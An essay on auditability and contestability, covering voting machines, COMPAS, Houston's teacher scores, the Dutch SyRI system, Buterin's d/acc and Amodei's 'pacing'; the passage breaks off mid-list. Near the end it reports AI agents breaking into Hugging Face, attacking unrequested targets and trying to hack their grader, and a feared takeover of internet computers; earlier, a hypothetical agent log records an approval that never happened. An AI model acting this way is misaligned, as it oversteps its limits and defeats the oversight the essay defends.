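# Auditability: should systems that outsiders cannot check or challenge be deployed?

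## What it means for a system to be checked and questioned

A system is auditable if an outsider can gather enough evidence to confirm or refute claims about it. People have long argued over whether technologies and institutions that aren't auditable should go into use, in areas such as elections, pollution control, welfare, hiring software and online platforms. In 2026 the argument is most active over AI. Voting machines are a simple example, since some report only a total, while others also leave a paper ballot for every voter that anyone can recount.

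In November 2006, voters in Sarasota County, Florida, used touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. *Elections* (Barkakati, 2008), testimony to a House task force from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that 18,412 of the county's 142,532 ballots, nearly 13 per cent, showed no choice for the US House of Representatives. The rate in the district's other counties was about 2 to 6 per cent. Florida certified the Republican, Vern Buchanan, as the winner by 369 votes. The margin triggered a recount, but *Florida's District 13 Election in 2006* (Ash and Lamperti) points out that this meant querying the same machines again, which changed nothing. The GAO later found that the software on 115 sampled machines matched the certified version, and its testers cast ballots in 112 different ways without finding an error. It concluded that a machine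 fault was much less likely, but it could not rule one out because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election.

Northampton County, Pennsylvania, had a more dramatic failure in November 2019 but corrected it much more easily. Its new machines gave Abe Kassis, a candidate for judge, 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots, according to a New York Times report quoted on Election Law Blog. The machines also printed a ballot for each voter. The county's acting registrar, Hess, wrote in *Statement from Northampton County's Election Office* that the state told the county to tabulate from the paper instead of the machine count. Kassis won the paper count, 26,142 to 25,137. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pennsylvania election fiasco with new voting machines* (2019) reported that the error arose because nobody had set up the machines for a change in the ballot's format.

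Paper does not settle everything. Ash and Lamperti think that a confusing screen layout caused at least part of the trouble in Sarasota. If so, a paper record might only have confirmed the 18,000 blanks. In Northampton, the machines that miscounted the votes also printed the ballots, so the ballots were good evidence only to the extent that voters had looked at them. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) cites an experiment in which 7 per cent of voters noticed when a machine printed one of their votes wrongly. Northampton was also lucky that its error was so large. If the machines had shifted two votes in every hundred from Kassis to the other candidate, Kassis would have lost by about a thousand votes, the result would have looked ordinary, and perhaps no one would have opened the boxes.

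### Audit, auditability and contestability

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated claim or standard, done by someone other than the people who run it. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the criteria should be set beforehand, which stops an auditor from choosing the test after seeing the results.

Auditing is an activity, while auditability is a property that a system can have even if nobody audits it. Appel and Stark treat the two as successive steps, in which officials first create a trustworthy paper trail and then check the reported outcome against it. A county that locks its ballots away and never examines them has held an auditable election without auditing it. Louisiana cannot take even the first step because its voting machines are paperless. It is the last state to use such machines statewide on Election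 Day, according to Gibson (2026) in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*. The National Academies conclude in *Moving to Evidence-Based Elections* that a statewide recount is impossible in a state with such machines.

A decision system is contestable if a person affected by a decision can bring a challenge to someone who can reverse it. The idea is much older than computers. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) groups the right to appeal a court's decision and the right to challenge an election with Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Specialists in voting security use the word more narrowly. They call a voting system contestable if it can produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software error has changed that outcome.

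The narrow sense explains what went wrong for Christine Jennings, the Democrat who lost in Sarasota's district. The House of Representatives set up a task force to hear the complaint, but Jennings had no ballots to show it. Ash and Lamperti estimated from voters' choices in other races that the missing votes would have reversed the result, but they knew of no court that had ever overturned a count on statistical grounds.

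### Why publishing information or giving a reason is not enough

Transparency means that information is available about how a system works, what data went into it and where its owners use it. Explanation means giving a reason for what the system did. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish both from auditability but acknowledge that both help an auditor.

Transparency does not guarantee that a system can be audited. Even if the maker of the Sarasota voting machines had published all of its source code, nobody could have determined from the code how 18,000 people had meant to vote. The GAO had something close to that access, since it watched the manufacturer rebuild the software from a copy that the state held. A company's accounts, by contrast, can be auditable even if it publishes very little, because it can open its books to an auditor in confidence.

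Explanation falls short for a different reason, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out for automated decisions about individuals. Suppose a lender approves a loan when its model estimates that the probability of repayment is above some threshold τ. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the applicant's true probability of repayment, given accurate data, is above τ while the lender's estimate is below it.

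Common explanation tools change the inputs slightly and measure how the output changes. Suppose such a tool shows that a rejected loan applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a *larger* loan. That looks absurd, and if the applicant is right that asking for more shouldn't help, the model is wrong about either this application or a similar one. But this doesn't show that the model was wrong about this applicant, so the lender can concede the oddity and still refuse the loan.

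### What an audit needs

An audit needs a claim or standard to test, evidence that the audited party cannot choose, an auditor who is free to report, and some consequence if the auditor finds a problem.

An audit needs a specific claim to test. COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had marked Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) take this dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the standard of fairness. Accountants recognised this problem earlier.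 *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, treats suitable criteria as the frame of reference an auditor needs to measure against.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) defines what makes a claim about an AI agent auditable. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as sending email. "Our agent is safe" is not an auditable claim, whatever the logs show. A better claim is that all the attachments a firm's agent emailed to outsiders in March complied with version 3 of a written policy. The firm must also name the records needed to check the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

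It matters who writes the records an auditor uses. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve such an email in advance through a separate authorisation server. That server has no record of an approval, and the mail gateway's log confirms that the email was sent. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and might not have investigated further.

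One proven exception of this kind refutes the firm's claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that they saw every relevant email and that each one complied. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered a log entry, but not that every event was logged. When a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than pass or fail, and the GAO reached roughly the same conclusion in Sarasota.

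Public auditors have written the same need into their founding principles. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from INTOSAI, the international body of national audit offices, calls for unrestricted access to information. INTOSAI spells this out as "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to the documents an audit office needs. Without it, an organisation can in effect determine the audit's finding by choosing what the auditor sees.

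The declaration also says that audit offices should have both the right and the obligation to report on their work, and should decide the content and timing of what they publish. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a similar rule to audits in which AI systems do much of the work. The AI may gather evidence, but a named human issues the opinion and must have the authority to withhold it. An auditor's freedom to report depends a good deal on their relationship to the organisation being audited. Cen and Alur distinguish the organisation's own staff, outsiders it hires, and outsiders it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits.

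The last need, for someone to act on the findings, is the easiest to forget. ICAEW lists the elements of a professional assurance engagement as three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Acting on the report is not on the list and is left to somebody else. INTOSAI does include follow-up on an audit office's recommendations among its principles. In Northampton, the check took effect at once because the state could order the county to use the paper count. Some states go further and require a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. If the check leads to a full hand count, its result replaces the machines' result.

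### What a challenge needs

A challenge starts with one person and one decision, and it has its own requirements: notice, reasons, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and a remedy. For example, a student might challenge a failing grade that a university gave because its software flagged the exam for cheating.

The student first has to learn that someone made a decision and that software played a part in it. The student then needs reasons that can be disputed, and "The software gave your paper a high score" offers nothing to dispute. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied the submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found calls for notification of the decision, an explanation that gives a person grounds to object, and a process that people could actually use.

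Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should sway a decision-maker that is honest about its own standards. The data about the person may be wrong, for instance if the university gave the software someone else's exam. The decision-maker may have ignored a fact that would override the prediction, such as a recording of the student writing the answers unaided. Finally, other equally well-supported models may disagree about this student, in which case the verdict depends partly on which model the university happened to pick.

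None of this helps if the appeal goes to a clerk who can only read the software's output back to the student. The reviewer needs authority to set the decision aside, and a successful appeal has to lead to a remedy, which here would mean restoring the mark and clearing the student's record. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a set of questions for assessing AI risks, counts both review and redress as part of contestability. It also recommends that designers build in ways to object from an early stage, whereas most of the Australian submissions described an appeal after the decision.

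To challenge a decision is to argue that it may have been wrong. This differs from what researchers call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as when a lender tells a rejected applicant to pay off other loans and apply again. That advice is based on the assumption that the refusal was right, so an institution that offers only recourse gives people no way to object.

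### Products, single decisions and organisations

Much confusion comes from presenting a check of one thing as a check of another. Cen and Alur's example of checking a product is the American car industry, where regulators test vehicles against safety and emissions standards and can verify manufacturers' fuel economy claims. Reviewing the student's exam checks a single decision. A financial audit checks an organisation by looking for fraud and testing whether its financial reports are accurate and complete.

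A good result on one kind of check does not carry over to the others. If a cheating detector wrongly flags one honest student in a hundred, it might pass a product test comfortably, but a university with 2,000 honest students would still accuse 20 of them. Freiesleben and colleagues point out more generally that anyone who decides by threshold has accepted some wrong decisions in advance. So certifying the software does not settle a student's claim that it erred in their case, and a successful appeal does not show how the software treats other students.

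Elections can require checks on a product, a single result and an organisation. The voting machines that failed in Northampton did so because of how the vendor had set them up. The same model ran in Philadelphia that day without significant problems, so evaluating the product alone would have missed the fault. The recount corrected a single result, but it relied on the election office having kept the ballots secure. Appel and Stark want separate checks on that security, because even a careful recount of tampered ballots can replace a right result with a wrong one.

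### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets someone send a system inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. Anyone who uses ChatGPT has roughly this kind of access. An auditor can learn a lot from it, but will miss failures on inputs that nobody thought to try.

White-box access is permission to examine a system's internals, such as an AI model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors with this access can search for failures more efficiently and retrain a model slightly to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities.

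In Sarasota, the GAO cast test ballots and compared the machines' software with source code that it and others had reviewed. Neither check could substitute for an independent record of the votes.

People can agree on all these definitions and still disagree about whether to deploy a system that outsiders cannot check or challenge. Some would refuse to deploy it. Some advocates of fast progress also want outside checking first, though for different reasons. Others would judge the system by its results, and still others think audits reassure the public more than they reveal. The disagreement depends on whether engineers can build a check into the system itself, how much an auditor has to see, whether auditors can be independent of those they audit, what legally required audits have achieved so far, and whether affected people can challenge the system successfully.

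## The case for refusing systems that outsiders cannot check

People who would refuse to deploy uncheckable systems tend to give their reasons one at a time. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every complicated system makes errors, and errors that nobody outside can find tend to persist.
2. An institution with power over people owes them reasons that they can test.
3. An operator whom nobody can check has an incentive to cut corners.
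4. Waiting until outsiders can check a system, or using one that they can check already, costs less than the harm described in 1, 2 or 3.
5. So nobody should put a system into use until outsiders can check it and the people it affects can challenge it.

The conclusion needs premise 4 and at least one of the first three premises, which apply to different systems. The worry about hidden errors applies to every system, though it would be absurd to audit a pocket calculator as thoroughly as a voting machine. The duty to give reasons falls mainly on public bodies making decisions about people, and it would hold even if their software never made a mistake. The incentive to cut corners matters most in high-stakes uses, public or private, where the operator saves money and others bear the consequences of mistakes. Someone who accepts only one of these three premises should therefore want a weaker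 or narrower rule than the conclusion states.

### Errors that nobody outside can find

In Germany's 2005 federal election, roughly two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory and added them up at the end of the day. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, to protect Nedap's trade secrets. Two people challenged the election, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

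The court reasoned in part that a single fault in voting software can affect every machine that runs it, whereas someone falsifying a paper count has to work hard and will probably get caught. Polling officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but this would reveal only missing votes, not altered ones. Rereading the memory would have helped no more than the recount did in Sarasota. Tampering was also a realistic worry. According to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*, hackers had tampered with similar machines in the Netherlands in 2006, and the Dutch government then suspended electronic voting machines.

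This shows only that errors could have persisted in Germany. The court saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and it let the election result stand. That is some evidence against a large error like the one in Northampton County, but not against a small one.

Outsiders can find some errors without seeing inside a system. The company behind the COMPAS risk score has never disclosed how the score weighs the facts about a defendant. ProPublica still analysed the scores of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found racial disparities, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited as a reason for caution in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). ProPublica could do this because it later becomes known, at least roughly, whether a person reoffends, whereas nothing that happens after a secret ballot reveals whether the votes were counted correctly.

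The premise about errors is strongest where nobody outside can learn the right answer, so a general rule based on it should be modest. Someone outside needs a way to discover that the system was wrong. Depending on the system, this could be outcome data, a paper record or access to the code.

### Reasons that a person can test

The German judges held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge. Even strict official testing and certification could not make up for the lack of such a check, and publishing the source code would not help much, since only specialists could evaluate it. A machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to inspect would meet the requirement. The court reasoned that an election hands power from the people to their representatives, so monitoring it is a task for the people, and the government's own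 diligence is not enough. It allowed exceptions that serve other constitutional interests, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part.

This claim about what the state owes to people under its power also arises when a public body makes a decision about one person. Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, and an index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal it even to the district.

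The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the district's motion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Constitutional due process requires that a public school teacher facing dismissal be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

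The judge drew on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. They could question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that this violated due process. The judge thought the Houston teachers were in a similar position and in one respect had a stronger case, because a drug test detects a substance, while EVAAS is supposed to measure something as disputed as a teacher's effectiveness.

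The teachers also argued that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational, but the judge rejected this because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The two rulings suggest that a public employer may use a crude measure, but may not dismiss people based on a calculation they cannot check. The judge only refused to throw out the due process claim before trial, however, and the parties settled that October without a final judgment. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported that the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district had dropped its contract with SAS the year before.

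Wisconsin's judges had reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said Loomis had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which Loomis denied. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The trial judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that nobody could assess the accuracy of a secret formula.

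The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could see and dispute the scores, and could check the 21 questions and answers about criminal history that came with them, one of which gave the number of previous arrests as 12. All seven justices upheld the sentence but put limits on the tool. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. Every report that includes a score must carry warnings, including that the developer keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority defendants too harshly.

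The two courts disagreed because the score counted for more in Houston than in Wisconsin. Checking the inputs does not explain the difference, since Houston's teachers also received some of theirs, including a list of the students linked to them, and the judge thought this was not enough. Houston's district also called its score just one factor, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could ignore it, given the district's target for removing teachers. In Wisconsin, the trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this.

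That assurance is hard to check, since nobody can rerun the sentencing without the score. Loomis's lawyer conceded, though, that the defence would not have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and had turned down a brief from the company that made it.

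*Loomis* is therefore a weaker precedent for secret scores than it first appears. The court allowed the score mostly by forbidding judges to let it decide anything important. The warnings help less than the limits, because a judge who is told that the weights are secret still can't tell how much to discount the score.

All these rulings rest on duties that bind the state. A shop that uses a secret algorithm to decide which biscuits to stock owes nobody an explanation. Employers and lenders fall between the two, and extending these duties to them requires a further argument or a statute like the GDPR.

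### The incentive to cut corners

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. It linked records held by bodies such as the tax office, benefits agencies and local councils, and the law allowed 17 categories of data, from housing to tax. A model gave points for each warning sign. If the total passed a threshold and an analyst did not dismiss the match as a false alarm, the person could spend up to two years on a register of people worth investigating, and nobody had to tell them. Civil liberties groups sued, and The Hague District Court ruled for them in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

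The government said in court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. It would not disclose the model or the warning signs, because people could then adjust their behaviour. The judges replied that they could not check whether this description was true. They also could not tell whether the system linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a real risk because the government had used it only in what it called problem districts. They accepted that fighting fraud could justify intruding on privacy, but held that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify this intrusion, and that its provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

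The judgment also describes an arrangement in which hardly anyone had a reason to refuse a SyRI project. The agencies that wanted a project decided for themselves whether they needed the data. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. One of these, the labour inspectorate, could take part in a project and also made the final selection of suspects. No independent party reviewed a project before it began. The government carried out a privacy assessment when it drafted the law, but did not do a new one for each of the five projects that followed, and never explained to the court why not. This is what one would expect if officials faced no consequences for carelessness, though it does not prove that they were careless on purpose.

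Houston offers more direct evidence. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate a score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and everyone else's scores might change. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found the second reason even more troubling, because if one wrong score could alter all the others, no teacher could be sure of their own score without checking everybody's.

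Operators already have good reasons to be careful, since a district that dismisses good teachers ends up with worse schools, and fraud inspectors who chase innocent people waste their time. But these reasons only work if the operator finds out about the errors, and Houston had never looked. They are also weak when a mistake harms the operator little and the affected person a lot. The premise about incentives therefore supports a rule for high-stakes uses in particular. A film recommendation service has less need of one, because its customers will notice bad films and can leave.

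### What refusal costs

Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook and probably the weakest. Whether it holds depends on what people would use instead.

Germany had a good alternative to its voting computers. Supporters of the computers expected faster results, fewer spoiled ballots and less trouble finding volunteers. The German Federal Constitutional Court noted that paper voting normally produced a preliminary result within hours anyway, and that a machine with a separate record of each vote could prevent counting mistakes just as well. One of its judges, Andreas Vosskuhle, said the ruling did not exclude digital voting forever, according to DW's *E-Voting Judgment* (2009). Even so, the last Bundestag election in which voters could use voting machines was in 2005, according to *Voting machines* by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who runs Germany's federal elections.

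The Dutch case was less clear-cut, because the judgment doesn't settle how much the country lost by giving up SyRI. The Hague District Court did not require proof that the system worked. The government put welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute the figure but said SyRI had caught very little. The loss was at least limited, because the judges left in place the general law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud.

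Delaying a medical device that would save lives this year could easily do more harm than its hidden errors. People who judge systems by their results make this objection, and add that the usual alternative is a human whose reasoning is no easier to inspect. Anyone arguing for refusal has to answer both objections case by case.

Refusing to use a system in future is also much easier than undoing what it has already done. The German court found a constitutional violation but ordered no new election, because it gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place than to an error that had a marginal effect at most.

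### Two strict proposals

*Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, an October 2017 summary by the AI Now Institute (2017), a research centre at New York University, recommends that agencies responsible for matters such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems. The institute applied the term not only to secret code but to any system that an agency uses without review or validation, even one the agency built itself. At a minimum, it wanted such systems to be open to public auditing, testing and review. Its main reason was due process, and it cited the Houston teachers as a sign that others were moving the same way.

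New York City was an early test. Its council was already considering a bill on the subject, and a 2018 law led to a task force on the city's automated decision systems. AI Now was unhappy with how this went and published a rival account, *Confronting Black Boxes*, which Rashida Richardson edited in 2019. The city also created a new post to oversee such systems. Richardson objected in a Vox article that whoever held it would have neither the mandate nor the power to reveal which systems the city was using. In AI Now's home city, the proposal had not produced a list of the systems it was meant to cover or led to the removal of any of them.

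In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to building a model that nobody can follow and then using a second tool to explain it. Such an explanation only approximates the model, and it misleads wherever the two disagree. Rudin wants designers to build interpretable models from the start, meaning models that a person can follow, such as a short table of points. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, restates this as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

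Criminal sentencing is a favourable case for Rudin. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using four facts about a person (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If that result holds up, courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy. But Rudin's rule requires proof that no good interpretable model exists, which is very hard to provide. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that the rule, "if enacted", would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions; in 2021 it was still only a proposal. A less strict rule would ask the deployer to try seriously to build an interpretable model and publish how it compared.

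The two proposals would treat some systems in opposite ways. If the Dutch government described SyRI correctly, it was a simple decision tree, which is about as interpretable as a model can be. It would have passed Rudin's test but failed AI Now's, because outsiders could not see it. A large neural network that independent testers can examine freely might pass AI Now's test and fail Rudin's. AI Now's test is closer to the argument for refusal because it covers whether outsiders can check the system, while Rudin's rule makes checking easier once they have access.

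### How much checking is enough

Critics can say that any such rule is impossibly strict. Modern software is too complex for anyone to understand completely, companies have legitimate secrets, and people will game a formula once they know it. These would be good objections to a rule that everything must be public and comprehensible to everyone. The court rulings suggest a much lower minimum:

- The operator says in advance what the system is for and how often it errs among the people it will be used on. Wisconsin had no such figure for COMPAS.
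- Something other than the system's own output shows what the right answer was, or allows someone to work it out again. Nedap's machines left nothing of the kind.
- At least one competent outsider with no stake in the result can test the system, in confidence if necessary. SyRI had no such reviewer.
- A person whom a decision seriously harms hears about it, can see the data behind it, and can get a mistake corrected. Houston refused the correction even when it knew of a mistake.

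Complexity does not excuse a system from this standard, because a tester can compare its results with the right answers without understanding every step in between. Vendors can also keep their trade secrets. None of the three courts that ruled against a system ordered anyone to publish it. The Houston judge said that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone, and The Hague District Court declined to order disclosure of SyRI's model. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, said in *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government* that an agency can often describe a system and how well it performs without revealing the code.

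The risk that people will game a fraud model is a reason not to publish it, but not a reason to withhold it from an independent reviewer. The Hague District Court allowed for such review when it said the law needed either insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it.

Some of these systems would have needed more work than others to meet the minimum. The voting computers could already print their totals, but they needed a separate record of each vote that the voter could inspect. COMPAS needed a validation study on Wisconsin defendants and an outsider who could recompute a score. SyRI needed a reviewer from outside the fraud agencies and a letter to the people on its register. EVAAS would have been the hardest to fix, because each score depended on all the others. An auditor would have needed the whole data set, and the district would have had to set aside money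 to run the analysis again.

Elections need more than this minimum. A confidential expert review might be enough for a fraud model, but the officials who would choose the expert for an election owe their positions to elections, so the losing side has little reason to trust their choice. The German court's demand for a check that ordinary citizens can carry out makes sense for elections, though it would be excessive for a school district's payroll software.

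## Why some advocates of fast progress want outside checking first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, both want outsiders to be able to check the systems that matter most, though both would reject a general rule of holding technology back. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says the costs of delay are hard to overstate, but he fears that people who can't check each other's technology will stop sharing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks that AI companies can't agree on a safe speed unless someone can confirm that they are all keeping to it.

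### Speeding up defence first

Buterin introduced d/acc in an essay of November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. He argued that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Examples include air filters, secure software, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from a public recipe. Buterin proposed this because he had seen too many plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping that they use it well, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023).

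In the 2025 essay, Buterin describes what happens if one part of the idea is missing. Without the emphasis on defence, everyone gets more powerful tools for attack, which likely leads to a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

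Buterin regards closed technology in food and vaccines as a mild form of central control, because it lets developers resist public scrutiny. The leading projects in vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are proprietary, and he thinks this has already reduced public trust in them.

### Buterin's argument from trust

In September 2025 Buterin developed this complaint into a full argument in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. He first argues that people now depend on computers for their conversations, payments and medical records, and that a country that refused to use them this way would fall behind. But whoever makes a technology that others depend on may be able to spy on them or switch it off.

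A government that thinks a rival could have planted a hidden flaw in a system has a reason to buy only from its own side, even if nobody has found such a flaw. Companies and political factions can reason the same way. Each group ends up trusting only what it made itself, and small groups do worst because they can't make everything.

Buterin accepts that a closed product can be safe. Aircraft are safe, although passengers can't inspect the designs. But a closed product can't provide common knowledge of security, meaning that parties who distrust each other all know that a system is sound and know that the others know it.

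The second half of that definition matters. Suppose two rival countries use the same hospital software, made in the first. The first country's government has inspected it and found nothing wrong. The second country's spies steal the code, inspect it and reach the same conclusion. Both governments know that the software is sound, but the first doesn't know that the second knows. It still expects its rival to abandon the software, and may stop investing in it. If both had inspected the code openly, neither would have this worry. A public hand count of ballots works similarly, since each party's observers can see the other party's observers watching.

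Aircraft can be trusted without this because crashes are hard to hide, so a good safety record is strong evidence that they are safe. A good record is much weaker evidence that a system hasn't been sabotaged. If a telephone network has a secret way in, its record will look perfect until somebody uses it.

It is less clear how often people refuse technology for this reason. Germany's voting computers support Buterin's prediction, since the country gave them up even though the court found no sign of a malfunction. But billions of people carry phones whose workings they can't inspect. Nielsen partly explains this by noting that people can in principle opt out of Apple, Google and Microsoft but find it very hard in practice, so continued use is poor evidence of trust. Still, it suggests that distrust alone won't stop a convenient product from spreading among consumers. Buterin's prediction is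 more plausible for governments, which can afford to build or buy an alternative and have more to fear from sabotage.

### Letting the public take devices apart

One of Buterin's examples is from Massachusetts, where the state office that calibrated breathalysers withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from people accused of drunk driving. In 2023 the state's highest court excluded nearly eight years of test results, which cast doubt on about 27,000 convictions. Buterin proposes that people should have the right to take apart and inspect devices that monitor the public.

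The problem lay in how officials calibrated the breathalysers and in what they hid, so publishing the design would not have been enough. The right to examine machines in use would have helped more, because anyone with a machine and a sample of known alcohol content could have checked the reading without relying on the office's records.

Inspectors could open a random sample of devices instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of a large number of devices is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes no faulty ones is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one device in a hundred is faulty, inspectors who open 300 have about a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem. If one in ten thousand is faulty, that chance rises to about 97 per cent. Random inspection is therefore likely to catch a widespread fault but unlikely to catch a device that someone has altered to target one person. It also works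 only if inspectors can recognise a fault.

### Attackers and small groups

Engineers say a good security product, like a good lock, should hold even against someone who knows how it works but doesn't have the key. This is their standard reply to the objection that attackers can read open designs too. Secrecy also hides flaws from people who would report them. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and outsiders had no way to know how many there were.

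The reply is much weaker when the secret is itself dangerous. Publishing the parameters of an AI model that can plan a cyberattack gives an attacker the model, whereas publishing the design of an air sensor helps an attacker very little. Buterin's position partly allows for this, since d/acc favours technologies that are more useful for protection than for harm, and those are the safest to publish. But then openness can't be the whole answer for the most capable AI systems, where outside checks may matter most.

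Other critics doubt that small groups can build advanced technology at all. A large group can build anything a small one can, and usually more. Making solar panels takes mines, factories and a long supply chain, even though they seem like a decentralising technology because a household can own them. A country that tried to make them from scratch would soon run into bottlenecks. If this is typical, most people will always depend on producers they can't replace.

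This is a good objection to the hope that every community could make its own technology, but a weaker one to the demand for verifiability. Checking is often easier than building, and not everyone has to do it. A village that can't make a water meter can still test one against a measured bucket. The difference in difficulty is smaller for a modern computer chip, because finding a deliberate alteration may take equipment that few laboratories own. Most people would then have to trust those laboratories. They would still be better off than with a closed chip, provided the laboratories are independent of each other and at least one actually checks the chip. When a design is open, everyone can easily assume that someone else has checked it.

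Buterin has also admitted that it is hard to act on what outsiders find. The 2023 essay describes a scheme in which users could vote money towards public projects on Ethereum. Buterin proposed also letting them pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Buterin concluded that decentralised ways of dealing with harm are socially very hard to create, and that even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. Even if thousands of people can inspect a monitoring device, somebody still needs the authority to withdraw it.

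### Amodei's argument from competition

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argues for slowing, but not stopping, the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One reason is that AI has begun to help build its successors, which has drastically sped up progress since about that summer. Amodei was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

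Amodei calls the remedy "pacing". Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

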